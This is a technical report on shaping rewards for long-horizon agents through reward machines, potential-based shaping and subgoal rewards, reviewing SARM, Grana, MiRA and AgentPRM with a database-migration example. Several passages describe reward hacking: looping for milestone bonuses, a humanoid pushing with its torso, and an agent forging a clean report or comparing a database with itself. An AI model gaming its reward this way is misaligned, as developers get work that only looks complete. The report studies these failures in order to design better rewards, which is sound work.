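Suppose one copy in ten is faulty, and the check passes 5% of faulty copies and every sound one. Out of 1,000 copies, all 900 sound ones pass, as do five of the 100 faulty ones. A copy that passes therefore has a 900 ÷ 905, or 99.4%, probability of being sound. The agent can then receive the expected reward given this probability. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) does this for shaping rewards by weighting each state's score by its probability.

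Updating the belief correctly can greatly improve an agent's success rate. In the RM-VLM study, the vision-language model often misjudged whether a drawer or window was closed. On the task of closing and locking both, agents succeeded 16% of the time when the machine treated every label as correct. They did no better, at 13%, with a simple belief that ignored how events depend on each other. A belief that included these dependencies, such as the fact that a locked drawer can't open, raised success to 53%. With perfect labels, agents succeeded 97% of the time, so better tests would still have helped more than better handling of bad ones.

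A second test should work differently from the first, so that it doesn't repeat the same error. A program that has compared the old database with itself, as in Maria's story, will produce the same clean report every time. If two comparisons of the same copy made independent errors, a second clean report would cut the remaining doubt from about 0.6% to 0.03%. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) found that treating successive readings as independent gave poor results overall, while a method that accounted for how they depended on each other was much more robust.

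Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learned the reward machine itself from unreliable tests in simulated environments and got results comparable to those with handwritten machines.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) defines stochastic reward machines, in which the reward for each move is random but the moves themselves are not. In its example, an agent delivers ore to a market where prices vary. Such machines would suit a judge who reliably recognises a finished stage but scores its quality inconsistently. Despite their name, they would not help with a check that passes faulty copies.

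### Why a bonus for each milestone can backfire

The developer has to choose how much reward to give at each stage. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at Done and nothing before it, it learns slowly, for the reasons given earlier. The obvious remedy is to add a fixed bonus for each milestone.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how such a bonus failed in a 1998 experiment. Two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Brown University (2024) gives its students a similar example, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball may touch it repeatedly instead of scoring.

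The migration has the same kind of loop, because an agent that gets a bonus for each copy can increase its total reward by failing the check and copying again. The limit of three comparisons would cap that total, but many plans have no such limit.

A natural correction is to take the bonus back when the agent loses ground. Give each state a score, called its potential and written Φ, and pay the change in potential. Suppose Φ is 0 in the Copy states and 1 in the Check states, each move takes one step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent copies, fails the check and is back where it started:

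| Reward rule | Copy finished | Check failed | Discounted value of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

The second rule still gives a net reward of 0.1 per loop because the penalty comes one step after the bonus, and discounting shrinks it. The third rule, potential-based shaping, also discounts the new potential, so the net reward per loop is exactly 0.

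The second rule can also leave an agent with no reason to finish. Suppose the agent is one step from finishing, in a state with a potential of 1. If it finishes, it receives the outcome reward of 1, but the potential falls to 0, so its total reward under the second rule is 1 − 1 = 0. Waiting also gives a reward of 0. Under the third rule, finishing still gives 0, but each step of waiting gives −0.1.

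### When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. As Klassen explains, the proof compares the value of each action with and without shaping. If Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, then

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

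Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. The theorem has several conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state. With a reward machine, this means the pair (s, u).
- The shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the agent's return.
- If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state that the agent can't leave and that pays nothing more. The potential of that state must be 0.

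Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds a condition for any run that stops, whatever the discount factor. Over a run of N steps, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The start state doesn't depend on the agent's actions, but the final state s_N does. The potential must therefore be 0 wherever a run stops, including at a time limit. Grześ gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward but a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 109 and 900, so the agent chooses the second goal.

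For the migration, suppose the potential is 0 in Back up and rises by 0.2 with each stage, to 0.8 in Delete. It is 0 in both terminal states. With γ = 0.99, the moves pay as follows:

| Move | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The backup passes | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 | 0.198 |
| The copy passes | 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.196 |
| The comparison finds a difference | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.4 | −0.202 |
| The comparison is clean | 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.194 |
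| The switch passes | 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.6 | 0.192 |
| The deletion passes | 1 + 0 − 0.8 | 0.200 |
| A third comparison fails, and the agent calls an engineer | 0 − 0.4 | −0.400 |

In the last row, the agent loses all the reward it has earned. This is correct if calling an engineer is worth nothing to the company. If the company prefers an honest call for help to a forged report, it should give the Engineer state its own outcome reward when the call is justified.

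Equal spacing is only a guess. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal expected return from each state, which would make learning easy but isn't known in advance. For a task in which an agent collects four flags in order, Ng, Harada and Russell based the potential on the number of flags collected and the estimated total number of steps. A developer could similarly base the potential on estimates of how long each stage takes.

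Another option is to avoid setting reward amounts. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses an automaton only to rank pairs of runs, mainly by how many subgoals each completed in the right order, and then trains a reward model on the rankings. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than rewards taken directly from a reward machine.

The potential-based shaping theorem guarantees that the added rewards don't change which policies are optimal, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculated potentials automatically from their reward machines. The resulting rewards sped up standard learning in grid worlds, but in a simulation with continuously moving balls, they made every method perform worse when it had to learn several tasks at once.

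The intermediate potentials cancel in Grześ's formula, so if γ is 1 and the final potential is 0, shaping changes every run's total reward by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). When a language-model agent is trained with GRPO, subtracting the group average removes that amount. Eight failed runs remain tied, even if one failed at the backup and another at the switch. To benefit from this kind of shaping, the developer needs a training method that assigns credit to individual steps or stages.

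The alternative is to let failed runs keep their partial credit, which breaks the theorem's conditions. Suppose an agent can stop after the switch and keep a reward of 0.8, or attempt the deletion for a 70% chance of 1 and otherwise get nothing. Attempting the deletion earns 0.7 on average, so the agent does better by stopping. Without partial credit, it would do better by attempting the deletion. Partial credit may still be worth this risk early in training, when nearly every run fails.

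### Rewards that hold an agent in one stage

Some rewards are harmful even when the agent never goes in circles. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to catch a basketball and throw it into the basket. They consistently found that rewarding the catch made the humanoid explore the throw less.

The RDA system uses GPT-5 to divide an instruction into subtasks and write a reward with one term for each. It trains several policies, uses GPT-5 to find faults in videos of the results, and revises the subtasks and the reward. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a robot can keep collecting reward from an early term when it should have moved on. If holding the ball gives a reward of 0.05 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, holding it forever gives a discounted return of 5. If only one in 20 early throws goes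 in, a basket must give a reward of 100 for throwing to match holding.

Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy the current subtask as an input, which a reward machine's state would supply. The machine can also reward the catch only once. The potential should depend on whether the robot has caught the ball, not whether it is still holding it, because otherwise every throw would start with a loss, like opening the drawer in the earlier example. Shaping would still leave the best policy unchanged, but an inexperienced robot might rarely throw. Similarly, the migration's potential shouldn't fall when the agent takes the application offline to switch it over.

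Other conditions have to hold throughout a stage. In another of RDA's tasks, the humanoid had to push a package to a target with both hands. After the first revisions, it reached the target every time, but by leaning on the package with its torso. A separate model, GPT-4.1, rated how well it followed the instruction at only 0.30 out of 1. RDA then multiplied the reward for forward motion by the contact of whichever hand was touching the package less, so pushing with one hand or none brought no reward. This is a parallel plan in numerical form. After further revisions, the rating rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka, an earlier system that revises its rewards without watching videos.

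Most of RDA's advantage in following instructions came from analyzing the videos. In a test that added the components one at a time, dividing the task into subtasks raised success from 0.83 to 1.0 but the instruction-following rating only from 0.82 to 0.84.

Stages can also conflict when each stage's reward depends only on completing that stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated robot to run back and forth between two points. With a separate policy for each leg, the robot ran past each turning point at full speed before it could stop, and it completed about six laps per run. With a method that learned the whole task, it slowed down before turning and completed nine. In the migration, an agent trained only to copy quickly might store the records in a form that makes them slow to compare.

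### Whether to reward subgoals at all

These problems support Sutton and Barto's warning against rewarding subgoals. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a method for finding what to reward instead. The designer lists a task's objectives, asks why each one matters, and repeats the question until only fundamental objectives remain. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both reduce to "minimise time". The designer then chooses a measure of each fundamental objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds, and sets the weights by asking people to choose between hypothetical outcomes.

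Shi and Knox object that shaping rewards build in people's beliefs about how to do a task. A car that earns a reward for avoiding traffic may take an empty road that is slower. Applied to the migration, their questions give:

| Subgoal | Why it matters | Fundamental objective |
|---|---|---|
| A usable backup exists | The company can recover from a mistake | Lose no records |
| The copy is accurate | Nothing is missing or altered | Lose no records |
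| The application uses the new database | Customers can place orders | Keep the service running |
| The old database is gone | The company has one less copy to pay for and protect | Reduce cost and the risk of a leak |

Rewarding only these objectives would let an agent find a better method, such as copying each change continuously so that the application never goes offline. But some subgoals matter only when something goes wrong. If the company needs the backup in one migration out of 100, the agent gets the same reward in the other 99 whether or not it made the backup.

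Shi and Knox partly allow for this. If an outcome cannot be observed during training, they suggest measuring something that causes it. A backup that can be restored is a good candidate. They also accept shaping rewards if the signal is otherwise too weak, but they report no experiments, so it is unclear how often these rewards would be needed.

Potential-based shaping answers much of the objection, because it can't make a slow route to the goal better than a fast one. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is. Experience can then correct the designer's beliefs. But real training stops long before an agent has tried everything, so some errors may remain.

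The theorem also means that shaping can't enforce a step. If skipping the check is optimal under an outcome reward, it remains optimal after shaping. The machine for the migration enforces the check by giving the final reward of 1 only if the run has passed through a Check state with a clean report. Unlike shaping, this changes what counts as success.

A developer should therefore sort the subgoals before setting any rewards. If the company would reject a migration that omitted a step, such as the backup or the check, even when the final databases look right, that step belongs among the machine's conditions for success. If the step is only a usual way of reaching the goal, such as copying the largest table first, it should affect only the potential, if anything. To tell the two kinds apart, the developer can ask the people who took part in the task analysis why each subgoal matters.

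## What happened when agents were trained with stage information

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent with stages from an HTA. The closest evidence comes from four projects that got their stages in other ways and measured whether the stages helped.

| Project | Task | Who or what wrote the stages | Who or what judged whether a stage was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | Robot arms fold T-shirts | The researchers | People marked videos, and a model learned from them |
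| Grana | Robot arms assemble toys | The person using the system | People marked videos, and a model learned from them |
| MiRA | A language model operates websites | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Progressive point matching | Language models solve puzzles and mathematics problems | The problem generator, or a Gemini model reading a worked solution | A program or a Gemini model |

### SARM: shirt folding with stages marked by people

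In SARM, Chen and colleagues wrote two lists of stages for folding a T-shirt. The short list has five: grab the shirt, move it to the center of the table, flatten it, fold it and put it in the corner. The long list has eight, because it combines the first two stages and divides the folding into five movements. Annotators watched each video and marked the frames where each stage started and ended. The researchers discarded recordings that lacked a stage or contained serious mistakes, such as an arm hitting the table hard.

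Each stage gets a share of the progress scale equal to its average share of the time:

share of stage k = average over demonstrations of (time in stage k ÷ total time)

progress = shares of all earlier stages + share of the current stage × fraction of its time elapsed

In the earlier example, the flattened shirt had time labels of 0.50 and 0.75 in the two demonstrations. The average share of flattening is (0.50 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.625, so the flattened shirt now gets the label 0.625 in both. In the real data, flattening ends at 0.35 on both lists, although the researchers calculated the shares from different recordings.

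Within a stage, the label still measures elapsed time. Each stage's share of the scale also reflects how long the stage takes, not how much it matters. If copying a database takes five hours and the other four stages take ten minutes each, copying takes up 88% of the scale.

SARM uses two neural networks. The first identifies the stage from nine video frames, and the second estimates progress within that stage. Some training clips end with up to four earlier frames in reverse order, which gives the model examples of work coming undone.

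To test the model, the researchers recorded 36 attempts by a robot: 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures. A fixed rule used each reward model's progress scores to sort the attempts into these groups. The table shows how many it sorted correctly with each model, including ReWiND, which learns from time labels.

| Reward model | Successes | Partial successes | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
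| ReWiND | 12 | 8 | 7 | 27 of 36 |
| SARM, long list only | 12 | 3 | 5 | 20 of 36 |
| SARM, short list only | 10 | 11 | 11 | 32 of 36 |
| SARM without reversed frames | 12 | 9 | 9 | 30 of 36 |
| SARM | 12 | 11 | 12 | 35 of 36 |

In one failed attempt, the robot nearly finished folding the shirt, then crumpled it and put it in the corner. ReWiND gave the final scene a high score, but SARM did not. The two models performed similarly on a shorter task, unloading dishes from a rack, where SARM classified 30 of 36 attempts correctly and ReWiND classified 28.

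Chen and colleagues then used the scores to train a robot. They had 200 hours of demonstrations by people operating the arms remotely, and many of these were slow or clumsy. Plain imitation learns equally from every moment. In the weighted version, a moment counts fully if progress rises by more than 0.01 over the next 25 actions (just under a second), partly if it rises by less, and not at all if it falls. These are the successes in 12 trials per condition:

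| Training method | Starting from a flattened shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, all demonstrations | 1 (8%) | 0 (0%) |
| Plain imitation, only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 (58%) | 0 (0%) |
| Weighted by ReWiND | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) |
| Weighted by SARM | 10 (83%) | 8 (67%) |

Keeping only the quick demonstrations helped with flattened shirts but not crumpled ones, perhaps because it removed many examples of difficult flattening.

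SARM's advantage over plain imitation is much too large to be luck. Its advantage over ReWiND is less certain, because a gap as large as 8 to 3 would occur about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. SARM also differs from ReWiND in both its labels and its separate stage network, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

### Grana: stages described in words

SARM's stage network can identify only the stages it was trained on. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, built a reward model that reads the list of stages as text, so a user can supply a new list without changing the model's structure. It chooses the unfinished stage from the list, estimates how much of that stage is complete, and combines the two:

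progress = (completed stages + progress in the current stage) ÷ all stages

A robot that has finished six of nine stages and is halfway through the seventh has a progress score of 6.5 ÷ 9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw it was inserting, the score falls to 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67, but the robot keeps credit for the wing it has already attached.

The formula assumes that earlier stages stay complete when the current one fails. This is usually true of a toy airplane, but in the database migration, a failed comparison sends the agent back to stage 2. A developer would need the HTA's plan to know that this failure should erase more than the current stage's progress.

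For training, annotators mark where each stage ends and where the robot performs badly or loses progress, instead of assigning numerical scores. In a test with 12 annotators and 100 recordings, this took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 90% of the annotations without changes. Direct scoring took 2.6 minutes, and reviewers accepted 76%. Marking only the stages was quickest, at 1.1 minutes, but it missed failures within a stage.

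Cao and colleagues trained the model on 200 mostly short tasks, then gave it 15 labeled recordings of each of five longer tasks. SARM and Robometer received the same 15 recordings of each longer task. GPT-6 used Grana's stage-by-stage method without training on the tasks. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error, measured in stages, so 0.5 means half a stage.

| Task | Stages (up to) | GPT-6 | SARM | Robometer | Grana |
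|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric circuit | 3 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Fire truck | 9 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Airplane | 9 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Red car | 10 | 0.52 | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Pupgo car | 18 | 1.81 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Grana's advantage comes partly from its earlier training. To isolate the effect of the stages, the researchers compared the same model with and without them:

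| Model and task | Recordings of the task used in training | Error when estimating the whole task directly | Error when estimating stage by stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, airplane | 15 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, airplane | 100 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, red car | 0 | 4.54 | 3.07 |
| GPT-6, red car | 0 | 1.58 | 0.52 |

Part of GPT-6's large improvement comes from how the scale is divided. The correct answers give every stage an equal share of the scale. The stage-by-stage method does this automatically, while a model that estimates progress on the whole task directly may weight the stages differently. The airplane results are a fairer test because both versions could learn the scale from labeled recordings. In that test, using stages reduced the error by 17% with 15 recordings and by 13% with 100.

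Most of the remaining error on the red car came from choosing the wrong stage. Without any recordings of that task, Grana chose the correct stage 69% of the time and had an error of 1.38. When it used GPT-6's choices, which were correct 87% of the time, the error fell to 0.49.

The researchers also trained robots on the airplane and red car tasks, but not on the 18-stage task. They started with a robot that had imitated 20 demonstrations and succeeded 25% of the time, then added 12 new recordings and gave more weight to actions that increased Grana's progress score. Success rose to 58% on both tasks, compared with 42% when every action had the same weight. SARM2, a later version of SARM that also uses stages, did no better than equal weighting, with 33% on the airplane and 42% on the car. Using stages therefore isn't enough if the estimates of progress are poor.

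In a second round, all 12 new recordings were successes, so an outcome reward could not have distinguished useful actions from wasted ones. Weighting by Grana's scores raised success from 50% to 75% on the airplane and from 42% to 67% on the car. Each figure comes from only 12 trials. Over both rounds and both tasks, weighted training succeeded in 31 of 48 trials and unweighted training in 21.

Grana can also help a robot without further training. When a robot was assembling a toy tractor, the researchers used Grana to detect when it was stuck or had skipped a stage, for example by reaching for the drill before attaching a wheel. The robot then paused, predicted the results of four possible actions and took the one with the highest progress score. It completed nine of ten assemblies this way, compared with two of ten without the pauses. The researchers didn't test the same kind of planning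 with a different score, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the stage information.

### MiRA: subgoals written by a language model

MiRA is more similar to the database migration because its agent is a language model that uses software. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four subgoals for each task based on the instruction, an image of the first page and two example tasks for that type of website. For example, the subgoals for finding the total of an invoice were to open the invoices section, search for the invoice number, open the invoice and identify the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked after every action which subgoals the agent had reached.

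The researchers tested the subgoals by comparing them with the final results of an agent's runs. Of the runs that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded (a precision of 0.79). But only 60% of successful runs had completed every subgoal (a recall of 0.60). In the other 40%, the agent found another route or the checker missed something.

The share of subgoals completed was a better guide to a run's success than whether all of them were complete. The share had an AUROC of 0.84, which means that a randomly picked successful run had completed a larger share than a randomly picked failed run 84% of the time, with ties counting as half.

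These figures depend on the agent as well as the subgoals. With the same subgoals and checker, recall was 0.52 for an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.60 for one based on Gemma 3 12B and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that stronger agents reach the intended subgoals more reliably. A developer who validates a list of subgoals on one agent should check it again on any new agent.

Wang and colleagues turned the subgoals into a reward by training a model, the potential critic, to estimate progress from the agent's history and the current page. It learned only from successful runs. Its training labels rise by a quarter for each subgoal and increase steadily in between. If an agent reaches the first subgoal at step 3 and the second at step 5, the label at step 4 is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.375. The last quarter of the scale extends to the end of the run, so any final checks also count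 as progress. As in SARM, the label between subgoals depends only on elapsed time.

The agent's reward at each step is

r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is the outcome reward, P is the critic's estimate of progress, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and α is the shaping weight, set to 0.3.

The main test used WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on copies of a shop, its administration pages, a forum, a map and the code-hosting site GitLab. The comparison method, WebRL, uses outcome rewards and chooses new training tasks that resemble the ones the agent failed. Both methods started with the same version of Gemma 3 12B, which had already learned from demonstrations, and trained it for six rounds.

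| Website | Before training | WebRL | MiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 52.6% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| GitLab | 40.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Shop administration | 42.9% | 40.0% | 54.3% |
| Map | 23.1% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Shop | 17.8% | 20.0% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | 30.9% | 35.1% | 43.0% |

The overall gap was 7.9 percentage points. It was 6.4 points (30.4% against 24.0%) on the full set of 812 tasks from which WebArena-Lite was selected. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only 2.4 points (41.2% against 38.8%). That difference could be due to chance, because each figure had a standard error of more than 1 point.

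MiRA differs from WebRL in more than its subgoals, so the researchers removed its components one at a time. Without the potential critic, success leveled off at about 35%, the same as WebRL. This is the best evidence that the subgoal rewards helped. But other components mattered about as much. Replacing the rule for updating the agent reduced success to about 33%, and judging each action only by its immediate reward and the predicted outcome, rather than also using the rewards from the rest of the run, reduced it to about 37%.

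The agent's mistakes also changed. In the researchers' analysis, getting stuck partway fell from about 33% before training to 21% with MiRA, while stopping with a wrong answer rose to about 31%. Subgoals such as "open the invoice" help an agent reach the right page but don't ensure that it reads the right number. A developer would also need a criterion for the answer itself.

### Why the shaping theorem does not cover MiRA

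MiRA's reward looks like potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions, but it breaks several of them.

The first is that MiRA omits the discount factor γ, which is 0.9 in these experiments, from the theorem's required form, γP(s′) − P(s). An agent that gains one subgoal and loses it on the next step therefore keeps a net discounted reward of 0.3 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0075. Repeating this forever would yield a discounted total of only about 0.04, which is minor compared with the reward of 1 for success.

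A second problem is that the potential doesn't return to zero when a run ends. Before discounting, an agent that reaches three of the four subgoals and then fails keeps a reward of 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. This partial credit helps the agent learn from failed runs, but it also makes completing subgoals worth something in itself.

The third departure is how MiRA estimates whether an action was better than expected. It compares the rewards that followed, including progress rewards, with the prediction of a second critic trained only on final outcomes. The difference isn't a correct measure of the action's advantage in either the original task or the shaped one. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that keeping this critic separate worked better. In a smaller experiment, the success rate was 36.4% with separate critics, 32.8% when the second critic was also trained on progress rewards, and 30.9%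 without any progress reward.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the first version of the paper, had stated that the subgoal rewards were guaranteed not to bias the agent against the real goal. The later version says there is no such guarantee, and its own tests of the shaping weight support the correction:

| Shaping weight α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
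|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

When the subgoal reward had a weight of 0.5 or more, the agent did worse than with no subgoal reward. The researchers attribute this to the agent pursuing subgoals at the expense of the task. They chose the weight using tasks from WebArena-Lite, so the 43.0% result may be slightly too high. Developers who use stage rewards should test several weights, including zero, and judge them by the final result.

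### Progressive point matching: how the benefit grows with length

Progressive point matching is Fu and colleagues' partial-credit method, described at the start of the report. Their analysis compares outcome rewards with whole-run credit, which gives every turn the same reward, and turn-level credit, which rewards each turn for its own progress. The table shows how the signal-to-noise ratio changes with the number of subgoals, n, when the agent solves each one with probability p.

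| Reward | Each subgoal depends on the one before | All subgoals are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Proportional to p^(n/2) | Proportional to p^(n/2) |
| Whole-run credit | Proportional to 1/√n | Proportional to 1/√n |
| Turn-level credit | Roughly constant | Proportional to √n |

Suppose p is 0.5 and a task grows from 8 subgoals to 32. With an outcome reward, the ratio falls by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096. With whole-run credit, it halves. With turn-level credit, it stays about the same for a strict sequence and doubles for independent subgoals. The number of runs needed for an equally clear update is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio, so it increases by a factor of about 17 million with an outcome reward and by a factor of four with whole-run credit.

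Whole-run credit is noisier because turns that achieved nothing share the credit with turns that made progress. In a strict sequence, turn-level credit doesn't improve as the sequence gets longer, because most runs fail early. At p = 0.5, an agent reaches about one subgoal per run on average, however many remain.

The researchers tested both kinds of task. The model solved several unrelated arithmetic puzzles in the first task. In the second, it applied a series of operations to a matrix, such as rotating it, and each operation used the result of the one before. The model learned faster with turn-level credit than with outcome rewards on both tasks, and the advantage grew as the tasks got longer. It grew more slowly for the strict sequence of matrix operations, as the analysis predicts.

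They also extended the generated mathematics problems mentioned earlier to a solution path of length 24. The untrained model solved 5.6% of these. Outcome rewards raised this to 9.1%, whole-run credit to 8.9% and credit for each segment of the reasoning to 19.1%. Segment-level credit worked only when combined with an outcome reward. Without one, success was 6.3%, possibly because the model didn't learn to present an answer within the length limit. A routine GRPO step that rescales rewards within each group also reduced success to 7.1%.

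For real mathematics problems, a Gemini model wrote reference solutions and a list of subgoals based on them. The gains over outcome rewards were smaller and less consistent. Success rose from 44.1% to 45.9% on held-out problems and from 35.4% to 37.9% on problems from HMMT, a 2025 student competition, but fell from 56.0% to 53.5% on problems from AIME, another student competition. On a set of problems that the model being trained could almost never solve, partial credit provided a training signal from about 95% of runs, compared with 0.2% for outcome rewards.

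A reference solution is only one way to solve a problem, so a run that reaches the final answer gets full credit for every subgoal, even those it skipped. Only runs that reach the answer can earn the maximum. Fu and colleagues use this to prove that the partial-credit and outcome rewards have the same best policies, provided that some policy always succeeds. The proof therefore doesn't cover the earlier example of an agent that does better by stopping before a risky deletion.

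The shortcut rule would also be wrong for some of the migration's subgoals. An agent that skipped the check but ended with the right databases would get full credit for checking.

The researchers also tried giving credit only when the model reached the subgoals in the same order as the reference solution. This made the model explore much less. An HTA plan that lets the model reach subgoals in any order could prevent this.

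### How finely to cut the stages

These experiments provide little evidence on how many stages a task should have. SARM comes closest to a direct test. The version trained on the five-stage list sorted 32 of 36 attempts correctly, while the version trained on the eight-stage list sorted 20. But the researchers had 500 recordings for the five-stage list and 200 for the eight-stage list, and the two sets contained different demonstrations. They attribute the weaker result to the smaller and less varied set. The model trained on both lists sorted 35 correctly, but it also had the most recordings. Separating the effect of the number of stages from the effect of the training data would require annotating the same recordings with both lists.

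MiRA's researchers varied the number of subgoals from three to six and measured how well completing them predicted success:

| Number of subgoals | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

Completing every subgoal on a longer list is stronger evidence that a run succeeded, but a longer list also causes more of the successful runs to miss at least one subgoal. A supervisor deciding whether to trust a finished run might prefer six subgoals, while a developer who counts any run that misses one as a failure might prefer fewer. The researchers didn't train agents with the different lists, so the table doesn't show which number of subgoals gives the best reward.

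Progressive point matching kept the subgoals the same and varied how finely the method assigned credit. On the generated mathematics problems, whole-run credit worked better at length 8, but segment-level credit worked better at lengths 16 and 24. This suggests that finer credit is more useful on longer tasks, though it doesn't show that using more subgoals would help.

All these lists also divide the task without regard to how serious a failure would be. MiRA specifies the same number of subgoals whether the agent is looking up an invoice or creating a project. HTA's p × c rule would divide a task more finely where mistakes are likely and serious, but none of these studies tested this.

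### Stages, not task analysis

The studies support giving agents credit for stages, especially on long tasks. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons in which little else differed: Grana's estimates with and without stages, MiRA with and without its potential critic, and outcome rewards versus partial credit on the same generated problems.

None of these studies compared different ways of finding the stages. The researchers did not interview experts about cues, write plans for returning to an earlier stage or use a stopping rule based on risk. They may not have needed to, because anyone who has folded a shirt can list the main steps, and a language model can guess how to find an invoice. The results therefore show the value of having a reasonable list of stages, but not whether HTA or CTA would add to it. To measure that, a developer could train the same agent on the same task twice,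 once with a list written by a language model and once with a list produced by a task analysis. A database migration would be a better test than folding a shirt because a quick list is more likely to omit something that matters.

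## Judging the steps within a stage

MiRA's subgoals helped its agents reach the right web page but didn't help them read the right number from it. Similarly, an agent can reach the comparison stage of the database migration and then compare the old database with itself. Catching such mistakes requires judging the individual steps.

### From lines of a proof to actions

Process reward models began in mathematics, where a step is a line or short passage of a written solution. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers trained these models on solutions with a correctness label on every step. Expert annotators are expensive, so later methods produced the labels from continuations. This resembles the rollout values described earlier, except that a step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer.

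This test is generous. With 16 continuations, a step from which the model succeeds only 10% of the time is still labeled correct 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), so the label means only that success is still possible after that step.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's step as one cycle of reasoning, tool calls and their results. Developers can use a model that scores these steps to pick the best of several finished runs, to choose the next action during a run, or to supply rewards in training.

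The first use is often impossible outside a simulator. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that tries eight times to book a non-refundable plane ticket. A company can't run a migration eight times on its live database and keep the best result either, so each action has to be judged before it takes effect.

### Why an agent's steps are harder to judge

A web agent that opens the wrong page can press the back button and lose almost nothing, whereas a false line in a proof stays false whatever comes after it. Other steps look like detours but are essential. In an example from Xi and colleagues, an agent has to leave the page to log in before it can post a comment.

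The effect of a command also depends on the system it runs on, so a reader can't check it from the text alone, as they could a proof. The command that destroyed Grigorev's course platform would have removed only unwanted duplicates if the agent had loaded the right file. Whether a step makes sense also depends on the information the agent already has. Copying a table again is reasonable after evidence of a dropped connection, but not after evidence that the copying program alters the data.

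### AgentPRM: promise and progress

Xi and colleagues therefore don't ask whether a step is correct. Their model, AgentPRM, estimates two quantities:

promise of a step = chance that the agent completes the task after taking it

progress of a step = promise of this step − promise of the step before

Opening the login page takes the agent away from the comment box but raises its chance of posting, so the step has positive progress.

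The model learns from errors in both quantities. Suppose the true promise rises from 0.5 to 0.6. One model predicts 0.6 and then 0.7, and another predicts 0.6 and then 0.5. Every prediction is off by 0.1, but the second model scores a useful step as harmful. A training method that used only the errors in promise would penalize both models equally, while AgentPRM's method penalizes the second one more.

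To label the steps, the researchers ran the agent 16 times on each task. The last step of each run gets the run's actual result as its label. Labels for earlier steps combine later results with the model's current predictions, so the agent doesn't have to continue the task from every step. On a simulated shop, labeling each step by continuing the task from it used 1.9 times as many tokens and led to a lower success rate, 70.5% instead of 76.0%.

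The table shows success rates for a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. In TextCraft, it must make an item from the video game Minecraft. In every row but the first, a reward model guided a search that kept eight partial runs and tried eight next actions from each.

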